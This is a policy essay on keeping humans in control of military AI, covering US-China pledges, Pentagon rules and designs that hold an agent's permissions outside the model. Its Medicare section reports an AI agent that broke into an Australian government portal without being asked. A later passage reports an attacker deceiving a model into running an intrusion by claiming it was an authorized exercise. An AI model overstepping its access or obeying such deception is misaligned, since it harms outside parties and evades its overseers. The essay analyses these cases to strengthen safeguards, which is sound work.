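In September 2026, two participants in the same US-China dialogue, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, set out an American and a Chinese view in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang wants explicit red lines, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). These would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson argues that only humans should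 have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure, partly because the victim of an autonomous attack might struggle to tell whether it was ordered or accidental. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported them.

Kahl's pledge would rule out all AI interference with NC3, even if a president approved it, while Sisson's principle, and apparently Jiang's red line, would allow an AI-enabled attack on NC3 as long as a person had decided to begin it. Kahl's version is safer against a plotter, because deceiving that person would not be enough to set the AI on its target. But Sisson's version may have a better chance of acceptance, because a government that plans to attack its enemy's command network in a major war is unlikely to give up its best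 tools for doing so.

Sun sets the level of human control by domain. Nuclear command and control and the identification of targets for lethal operations must, in Sun's view, keep a human in or on the loop. Some intelligence and logistics systems could gradually move to running with no human in the loop, provided people could verify and trace what the systems had done. People would then not have to review routine actions such as fuel deliveries.

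However, domains are too coarse in some cases. A satellite that photographs an airfield and an agent that breaks into the airfield's computers both gather intelligence, but only the agent enters a foreign system. Sun is also willing to accept a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene, which is a weaker requirement than human authorization. Oktenli argues that if a system completes an action before its supervisor can step in, it has in practice acted without authority. He would base a system's autonomy on what the action affects and whether anyone can reverse it, which would distinguish the satellite from the agent.

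### Self-defence and other hard cases

Any workable rule has to let people and machines defend themselves, but almost every catalytic plot would look like a reason for self-defence. If an agent may do whatever it judges necessary to defend its owner, the exception will cover the acts the rule is meant to prevent.

The safest exception would therefore allow a system to destroy an incoming missile or uncrewed drone, but not to hit whoever launched it. A false alarm would then waste an interceptor instead of starting a war. Crewed aircraft should stay outside the exception where possible. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

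**Return fire across a border.** An artillery unit comes under fire, and its radar traces the shells to a gun two kilometres inside the neighbouring state. Software may shoot down the shells without human authorization, but hitting the gun is a cross-border action. An officer at the scene can be the accountable person for that decision, since soldiers under fire should not have to wait for permission from the capital. The officer's authority would cover only guns that are firing at that moment and would expire after, say, an hour. Human judgment still matters here because militants who wanted the two armies to fight could fire a mortar from beside a border post so that the return fire hit the post. A radar would locate the mortar correctly, but an officer who knew the area might doubt that the neighbour would open fire on a quiet morning.

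Air-defence interceptors can cross into a third state, and there isn't time for a human to approve each one. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Some early news reports blamed Russia, which would have meant a Russian attack on a NATO member. The next day NATO and Polish leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray during a Russian bombardment. Under a strict reading of the definition of a cross-border action, that shot would have needed a human decision because it took effect in Poland. For interceptors, the decision has to come earlier, when a commander chooses where to put the battery and in which directions it may fire. The commander can also warn the neighbouring state or seek its consent. If an interceptor's path might lead towards a nuclear power, the national leadership should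 make that advance decision.

**An automated cyber counterattack.** Jiang worries about defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity, because the other country may retaliate before it understands what happened. An agent may block traffic, disconnect machines and change passwords on its owner's network without asking, but it needs authorization to alter a system that belongs to someone else. Ownership is a better test than the attacker's apparent nationality, because attackers often work through computers they have taken over. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, similarly says that organisations using AI agents should define explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution, and have ways to interrupt an agent. The attacker may keep using a hijacked server while an officer considers the request, but the defender can often cut the connection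 at its own end.

China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a state that sees one coming cannot tell which it carries. Sun writes that distinguishing conventional from nuclear delivery systems is often technically infeasible, and that trying to separate them may be impractical or even counterproductive. He would focus instead on working out the intent behind a launch or activation as it happens. An authorization rule should go by what the other side would see, so launching such a missile towards a nuclear-armed state should need the same human decision as a strategic action, even if the launching side knows that the warhead is conventional. Jiang (2026) discusses how AI contributes to this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems, which specialists call entanglement.

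### The Medicare breach

A civilian incident in 2026 shows how an agent can commit a cross-border act nobody requested. OpenAI researchers had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

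OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in *Press conference* (2026) that the portal held non-sensitive information and that there was no evidence the agency's network had been compromised more broadly.

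The harm was small, but nobody noticed it for a long time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Albanese called the situation unacceptable. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese's government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

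The request for research worked like approval of a campaign, because people chose the purpose but the agent decided to enter a foreign government's computer. Sun's domain approach might have treated the intrusion as intelligence gathering, an area where he would allow some systems to run without a human in the loop. It is also unclear whether the red lines of September 2026 would have covered it. Jiang's list includes healthcare, but a statistics portal is hardly the "strategically important infrastructure" in Sisson's proposal. A rule requiring a human decision before an agent enters someone else's system would have applied regardless of how important the system was.

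This case supports only limited conclusions. Australia and the United States are allies, the agent belonged to a company, nothing suggests that anyone had deceived the agent, and OpenAI admitted what had happened. If a military's agent had done the same to a rival's warning network, the rival might have discovered the intrusion before anyone admitted it, and would have had little reason to believe that it was a research project.

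### Withholding the means to act

Instructions alone are a weak safeguard, partly because someone can deceive an agent into violating them. Oktenli cites an intrusion disclosed in November 2025 in which a state-linked attacker persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of the attack on roughly thirty organisations.

The locks on nuclear weapons are an older solution. Around 1960, the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, some of them with only a few American guards. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons there. These locks block the arming circuit until someone enters a code that higher command holds separately. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A soldier, thief or ally who has the bomb therefore cannot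 use it without the code.

An equivalent for AI agents would put the permission outside the model, as Oktenli recommends. It could work as follows:

1. The agent runs without the passwords, network routes or firing codes that a cross-border attack would need.
2. When it wants to attack, it sends a request to a separate system that it cannot modify.
3. That system shows an officer the request, along with evidence from other sources.
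4. If the officer agrees, the system issues a digital key that works only for the named target and effect, and only for a short period.
5. The weapon or network gateway checks the key and refuses to act without it. If no answer comes in time, nothing happens.

Torges also proposes two other protections. Cryptographic authentication would let a weapon confirm that an order is genuine, and limiting how much of the force any one controller can command would contain the damage if an attacker took over that controller. He expects commanders to welcome both because they protect commanders' control. Requiring a second person's consent is harder to get adopted because it constrains the commander, who usually has to approve the requirement.

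The comparison with nuclear locks fails in cyberspace. A bomb is useless unless its arming circuit works, so engineers know what to lock. An agent on a network may have many routes to the same target and may find one its owner did not know existed. Withholding passwords would not have stopped the agent in the Medicare case, because it did not need one. Its owner would have had to restrict which computers it could contact. Such restrictions are practical for an agent that sorts satellite images, but less so for one that has to investigate attacks across the internet.

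People also weaken locks that get in their way. Bruce Blair, a former officer in the US Minuteman missile force, said that the Air Force for years kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Either way, militaries are tempted to weaken locks because they want their weapons to work every time a leader orders their use, even though they also want them never to work otherwise. An officer expecting an attack could issue an agent's keys days in advance, and the separate system would then no longer restrain the agent.

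An enemy could also exploit the default of doing nothing by jamming the link between the agent and the officer. Missing a strike may do a state serious harm in wartime, but someone plotting a catalytic war would be trying to provoke the first shot in peacetime, when a state loses much less by holding fire until the agent can reach an officer.

Even a perfect lock checks only whether the right person gave the order, so it can't stop a plotter who has tricked that person into giving it.

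## What the United States and China agreed in 2024 and 2026

The United States and China have publicly agreed to much less than the coded locks and expiring approvals that a state can build by itself. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in one sentence, the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation. The 2024 statement is in the official record, but so far the evidence for the broader 2026 agreement is a television interview.

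### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, or official summary, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Reuters reported at the time that China's official summary carried a similar statement. This similarity gives the Lima statement some weight, because a statement that appears in only one side's summary may be no more than that side's impression of the conversation.

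The sentence does not mention AI, although the sentences before and after it do. In the much vaguer sentence that follows, the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China had used almost the same phrase in a December 2021 position paper on military AI. The paragraph seems to combine American wording about nuclear weapons with Chinese wording about military technology in general.

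### Where the wording came from

The United States, Britain and France had already made a stronger promise. In June 2022 Britain's defence ministry committed to keeping the country's nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. That summer, in a joint document submitted to the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States made much the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) identifies the joint document as the text that the Lima statement echoes.

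The word "informing" means the promise covers the people who check a missile warning before it reaches a president, as well as the president who acts on it.

The United States then tried to get similar commitments from China and Russia. Shortly before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that the two leaders were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command, but they agreed only to hold talks about AI. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, said the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia matching the one made by the three Western powers.

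The promised talks took place in Geneva later that month and went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into political and trade disputes. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest US arms sales to Taiwan.

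China also did not sign a broader declaration on military AI, adopted at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. Nearly 100 countries took part in the summit, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The non-binding declaration called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, nearly the wording of the 2022 document. Two months later Xi affirmed a version that no longer mentioned informing decisions. China may have had other reasons for not signing the Seoul declaration, which covered much besides nuclear weapons, but it evidently found the narrower wording easier to accept.

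The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019, in which Sisson, Sun and Jiang have taken part. Its members, some of whom had held senior government posts, had five years before the Lima statement to test ideas that officials could not yet discuss. It is hard to say how much the dialogue contributed to the statement. MacCarthy and Schonander think that each government kept humans in control of nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

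### What the sentence covers and omits

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the least, it is incompatible with a system in which software decides by itself to launch during a crisis.

The Lima statement omits most of what happens before the decision to launch. Software may still analyze satellite data, detect what appears to be a missile attack and report a confidence level to the president. It may also rank the options for a response. If the president orders a launch after a false warning from such a system, a human has still made the decision, as the statement requires. Someone plotting a catalytic war could therefore deceive the warning system and leave the decision to the president without causing a breach of the statement.

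The agreement on decisions to use nuclear weapons also doesn't cover conventional strikes or cyber operations, even when they hit nuclear forces. An AI agent that broke into a rival's missile-warning network would be interfering with the rival's nuclear command system (NC3), but it would not have decided to use a nuclear weapon.

Even within its narrow subject, the wording is loose enough to allow two unnatural readings. A leader could predelegate the decision to a machine, by ordering in peacetime that it fire if it detects a certain pattern of explosions, and then argue that a human controlled the decision by making it in advance. A leader could also argue that a human on the loop, who can only watch and stop a launch, has control of it.

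The statement is also not a treaty. It has no definitions, no inspectors and no penalty for breaking it, and either government could abandon it without notice. MacCarthy and Schonander say it was not a formal agreement. It does not cover any other nuclear power, including India and Pakistan.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

Chinese officials have supported human control in general terms for years but have disclosed little about AI in their own nuclear system. Xi's preferred phrase, that AI should remain "always under human control", is broader and less specific than the Lima sentence. According to China's account of his talks with Trump in Washington in September 2026, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

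China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A state that keeps such a pledge by absorbing an attack before it retaliates has less need for machines that can decide quickly. The US Defense Department has reported, however, that China is working towards what Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. China could consider this consistent with its pledge, since the enemy would have fired first. But if a third party had faked the warning, China's retaliation would be the first use of a nuclear weapon. The accuracy of the warning software would then matter as much as who gave the order, and the Lima sentence does not address that accuracy.

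Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are more specific than their government. Sun would require a human in or on the loop throughout nuclear command and control, not only for the final decision, and Jiang's red lines of September 2026 extend to autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. These experts do not speak for Beijing, but their positions show that somewhat wider limits can be discussed in China.

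### Saltini and Pan's objection

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, responded to the Lima statement within three weeks. They argue that keeping AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent the more likely causes of an unintended launch, which can arise even with a human in the loop. An AI system may report a threat that does not exist, produce a conclusion nobody can explain, or pass on data that an attacker has altered. It may also work too fast for its supervisors to keep up. Operators may trust it too much, or so little that they hesitate when speed is critical.

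Saltini and Pan want a limit on the probability of an accident instead of a rule about who decides, and their model is civil nuclear power. Early American regulations required reactor operators to install specific safety features. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a measurable benchmark: a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of a reactor's operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that states could similarly commit to keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million per year. Each state could then choose its own mixture of people and machines, provided the risk stayed below that limit.

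To estimate the risk, engineers would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might catch it. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a warning system invents an attack ten times a year. Other sensors fail to correct it one time in 100, operators checking the source data fail one time in 20, and a leader who receives the warning orders a launch one time in 1,000. The expected number of accidental launches per year is

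10 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000005,

or about one in 200,000 years. That is fifty times the limit Saltini and Pan suggest, so the state would have to add a safeguard or take the AI out. If leaders under pressure ordered a launch one time in ten instead of one in 1,000, the figure would rise to one in 2,000 years. In both versions a human makes the decision and the state complies with the Lima statement, although one system is a hundred times more dangerous than the other.

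The calculation supports Saltini and Pan's criticism of the human-in-the-loop rule better than it supports their alternative. Nobody can check such a small number against experience. If the yearly risk is constant, about 81 years without an accidental launch rule out only risks above roughly 4% a year, with 95% confidence. Any lower estimate depends on the numbers engineers put into the tree, and Saltini and Pan concede that human and organizational failures are difficult to quantify. They say the effort would be worthwhile even if nobody could confidently quantify the risk, because it would show that commitments such as human control are not enough by themselves.

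The method also has trouble with deliberate deception, because a plotter would look for a forgery that gets past several safeguards at once. If a good forgery fooled the other sensors half the time and then the operators half the time, a single attempt would have a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025 chance of causing a launch, fifty times the risk from a year of accidents in the original example. A state that didn't estimate the risk from deception separately could therefore meet a limit on accidental launches and still be very vulnerable to a catalytic plot.

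The case for the Lima statement is that its commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons rules out systems some people want. In 2019, two American writers on deterrence proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States build an automated strategic response system using AI, arguing that new weapons left a president too little time to decide. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to help launch its missiles if an attack had killed the leadership, though accounts differ on how much it left to people. Officials who oppose such systems can cite the public commitment. Another point in the statement's favor is that China affirmed the principle alongside the United States while their official nuclear talks were suspended.

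Saltini and Pan want Washington and Beijing to build on the statement, but they warn that it may create a false sense of security in the meantime. The worry is reasonable, but they offer no evidence that the statement has made any government less careful, so for now it is no reason to think the two countries would be safer without the statement.

MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as a possible model. They think official talks on AI should start with exchanges of technical practice, and that any resulting understandings could take the same form as the statement, with each side announcing a restraint it already thinks wise. They wrote this in July 2026, after the two governments had agreed in May to open a new dialogue on AI. They thought it unrealistic to expect the next phase of talks to produce red lines on subjects such as autonomous military escalation, but four months later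 Bessent announced something close to one.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year after Beijing in May and Washington in September. In Washington, they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

Bessent described the understanding on military AI the next day in an interview with the American business channel CNBC. The fullest account is a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called AI "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term. He gave three versions of what the presidents had agreed:

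- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Taken literally, the first version covers every military decision. It would forbid the automatic guns that both navies use against incoming missiles, so he probably did not mean it that way. The other two cover only "major" actions or operations, and only the last specifies timing, by referring to the launch. The Reuters report also mentions other safeguards without specifying them.

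Neither government appears to have published an official text confirming this by early December. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website on the day of the meeting, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It attributes no statement about AI to Trump and mentions no agreement on military operations. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account, but Xi had said the same thing in September, so they are weak evidence of a new commitment.

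Trump's account was less definite than Treasury Secretary Bessent's. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for super intelligence but had not discussed what the minimum would be. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. This does not contradict Bessent, because someone can oppose rules for AI companies and still want an officer to approve airstrikes. But Trump's remarks do suggest that the presidents had not worked through the details of a military rule.

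The American record on such claims is mixed. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent announced that the two countries would create a protocol on keeping powerful AI models away from non-state groups, and China's foreign ministry soon confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI. But the US government's fact sheet on the summit said that Trump and Xi had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The most likely explanation for Shenzhen is that the presidents did talk about keeping humans involved, and Bessent made a general exchange sound more like a rule.

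On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A week later, there was still no sign of a follow-up. The next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time. Trade may take up much of that meeting, since tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce are unresolved.

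Bessent spoke of a commitment by "both sides", meaning the United States and China. As he described it, the understanding does not include Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than any other country. Vladimir Putin was also in China, and he, Trump and Xi reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

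### What "major" and "involved" leave open

"Major" could refer to an operation's size or to its consequences, and the difference is crucial for preventing catalytic war. An invasion is major by either test. If a single AI agent disables a foreign radar for six hours, the operation is minor in size because it uses no troops and destroys nothing. Yet it could start a war, just as a missile strike could. A commander who wanted to leave such operations to software could sincerely say that they were not major.

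It is also unclear what counts as launching an operation. If a human only has to approve the campaign as a whole, an agent could later add targets in another country without breaking the understanding.

"Involved" is weaker than "authorized". Someone who wrote the agent's instructions or watched the attack on a screen was involved without approving it. The Lima sentence is a little stronger, because a person with "control over the decision" must at least be able to change it.

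The term "super intelligence" is also ambiguous. The understanding covers any software that can direct an attack if the term is a new name for AI, but it may cover nothing either military uses today if the term means only systems more capable than people. A much simpler program can still fire at the wrong target. Xinhua's English report uses "artificial intelligence", so the two governments may not be describing the same systems.

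| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons covered** | Nuclear weapons | Apparently all weapons |
| **Act covered** | The decision to use them | Launching a "major military operation" |
| **Person's role** | Keeps control of the decision | Is "involved" |
| **Form** | Political statement, not a treaty | Oral understanding with no published text |
| **Source** | White House readout; similar statement in China's summary | Bessent's CNBC interview |

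### Whether either would stop a deceived agent

The Lima statement applies only to nuclear use, so it would not stop a deceived agent from starting a conventional war. It would become relevant if that war escalated and someone proposed letting software decide on a nuclear launch.

The Shenzhen understanding might prevent a catalytic war if both militaries followed it. Suppose a third party feeds false radar tracks to an agent that controls a battery of long-range missiles, and the agent concludes that the other side's fleet is attacking. Firing fifty missiles at that fleet would be a major operation under any interpretation, so a human would have to be involved before the agent fired. If that person had to approve the launch and had another way to locate the fleet, the plot would probably fail.

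The rule may not cover smaller attacks. If the same third party tricked an agent into disabling one radar or firing one missile from a drone, the owner could argue that this was not a major operation. A plotter only needs an attack large enough to provoke retaliation, so they would have good reason to choose one small enough to escape the rule.

Neither commitment would help if the plotter also deceived the human. An officer who approves a strike based on the agent's own summary is involved, and a president who believes a false warning still controls the decision. The commitments require a person to have a role, but they don't specify what that person must know or how much time they must have to check it.

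If Trump and Xi produce a text in Miami, two changes of wording would make it much more useful. Replacing "major military operation" with "any attack on the other country's territory, forces or systems" would cover an attack on a radar or a strike with a single missile. Replacing "involved" with "approves beforehand, on evidence from outside the AI system" would mean that an officer who only watches does not meet the requirement, and would give the approver a better chance of noticing a forgery. Both governments might resist the broader scope because it would restrict cyber operations that they prefer not to discuss. A promise limited to AI-initiated attacks on each other's nuclear command systems would be easier to accept and would still go beyond what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. Sisson and Jiang have proposed something close to this.

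## National rules, United Nations votes and suppliers' terms

The Lima and Shenzhen commitments do not cover many conventional and cyber attacks. Any requirement for human approval of those attacks has to come from a government's own rules, an international agreement or the company that supplies the AI. The most detailed public rule is a US Defense Department directive. It requires senior officials to approve most types of autonomous weapon before the military develops or fields them, but it does not require anyone to approve each strike, and it exempts cyber weapons.

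### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A missile that an officer aims at one foreign radar is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that crosses the border to look for any radar of that type is autonomous.

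The Pentagon must design both kinds of weapon so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, a phrase the directive does not define. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The same is true of the 2023 version.

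The main check is a review by three senior officials, held before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or request operator input. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review.

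Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships against sudden attack, such as the Phalanx gun, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The last exemption is the most worrying for catalytic war, because a device that disabled a neighbour's radar with a burst of microwaves might qualify, and the neighbour could still take the loss as the start of an attack.

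In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver removes only the reviews, so the human-judgment standard and the laws of war still apply. But the directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Officials are most likely to ask for a waiver during a tense standoff with a rival, which is also when a plotter is most likely to act. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit the use of waivers and make its reviews transparent.

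The reviews offer some protection against deception. The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who take countermeasures, and its definition of failure includes spoofing and decoys. In the earlier formula for the chance of war, such testing lowers *a*, the chance that the system accepts a deception. It does not change *h*, the chance that a person then approves the strike, which stays at 1 for any weapon that may fire by itself. Officials approve the weapon months or years before it fires, so they will not see the false radar track that triggers it.

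### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It would therefore require review of a drone that found and bombed a foreign radar, but not of an agent that hacked into the radar and switched it off. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively.

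Just Security finds it unclear which of the Pentagon's categories would cover "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's idea that AI would plan, test and carry out actions of many steps. Suppose an agent chooses ten targets and sends them to ten ordinary missiles. Each missile looks semi-autonomous because it hits only the target it receives, and the agent looks like planning software, but no person has selected a target. On a strict reading, the agent's choices don't count as an operator's, because the directive defines an operator as a person. It would be safer for the Pentagon to say so than to rely on every weapons programme reaching that conclusion.

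The term "specific target group" is also vague. Just Security raises the question of whether a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks may hunt them one by one if they scatter before it arrives. If some of the tanks had driven into a neighbouring country, the answer could determine whether a second state entered the war.

Despite these gaps, Just Security found no reports as of July 2026 that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. It adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying one.

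### The overdue revision

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defense secretary, until 3 September to update the directive. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the military's use of AI, but it also requires the update to respect the chain of command. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises government contractors, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December.

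Congress may make some of the directive's requirements law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the review process into statute and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system. It would also require records of how each system selected its targets and set up a database of failures and near misses. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

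The bill would still permit a human on the loop, since it calls for supervision and "ultimate human responsibility" but not human approval of each attack. Someone can be responsible for a strike they learned about afterwards. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would give the Pentagon's independent testing office more to check, although the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

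The US military is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### American law on nuclear use and war

The rules are stricter for nuclear weapons. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a key, not just a failure to object. The provision is a human-in-the-loop rule for the last stage of a launch. It does not cover the software that warns the president of an attack, and it carries no penalty because it is a statement of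 policy.

The executive branch has promised more. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that in May 2026 the administration said it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. A month later, NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove the human from the same two stages. The promise stands, but the internal ban no longer seems to be in force, unless the new memorandum's classified annex or later guidance restored it.

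The Senate committee's bill would fill part of this gap by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier.

American law specifies which people may start a conventional war. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Presidents of both parties have claimed the authority to order limited strikes without asking Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities. The president must end their involvement after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal needs more time, unless Congress approves it.

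Congress wrote this law for presidents and troops, so it is poorly suited to an AI agent that has been tricked into attacking. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that American air operations over Libya were not "hostilities", partly because they exposed US forces to little danger. In 2025 the Trump administration reportedly made a similar argument about strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. An agent that disabled a foreign radar would put no American at risk, and government lawyers could say that it had sent no forces anywhere. Even if the law did apply, the report to Congress could come up to two days after the attack.

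The rules for offensive cyber operations are mostly secret. A 2012 presidential directive, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, required the president's specific approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 Trump replaced it with a classified memorandum that reportedly lets the defense secretary approve more operations without going back to the White House. The Pentagon must notify congressional committees of certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours after carrying them out. It is not publicly known whether an officer who approves an operation must also approve each new computer that an agent decides to attack.

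Covert action by the CIA requires a written finding from the president. A finding authorizes a programme, which may run for years and include many separate strikes. It therefore approves a campaign, in the sense used earlier, and an AI agent could act on false evidence while carrying out that campaign.

### China and the other nuclear powers

China's missile force takes its nuclear launch orders from the Central Military Commission, the body that directs the armed forces. The constitution puts the commission's chairman, currently Xi Jinping, in overall charge of its work. A general who fired a nuclear missile without the commission's order would break the most basic rule of China's military system, as would anyone who let software fire one. China has not published the details, such as whether the chairman needs other leaders' consent or may delegate the decision.

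The Communist Party keeps such tight control because it fears disloyal commanders, but a leader who does not trust generals with the decision is also unlikely to give it to a machine. This safeguard is weaker for conventional weapons, which officers far below the chairman must be able to fire. For these, China has stated only a principle. Its white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons to remain under human control, to prevent unauthorized actions.

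China's position on autonomous weapons is also narrower than it first appears. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Most readers take this to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. On that reading, a drone that its operator could recall would be acceptable, even if it chose its own targets in another country and nobody recalled it in time.

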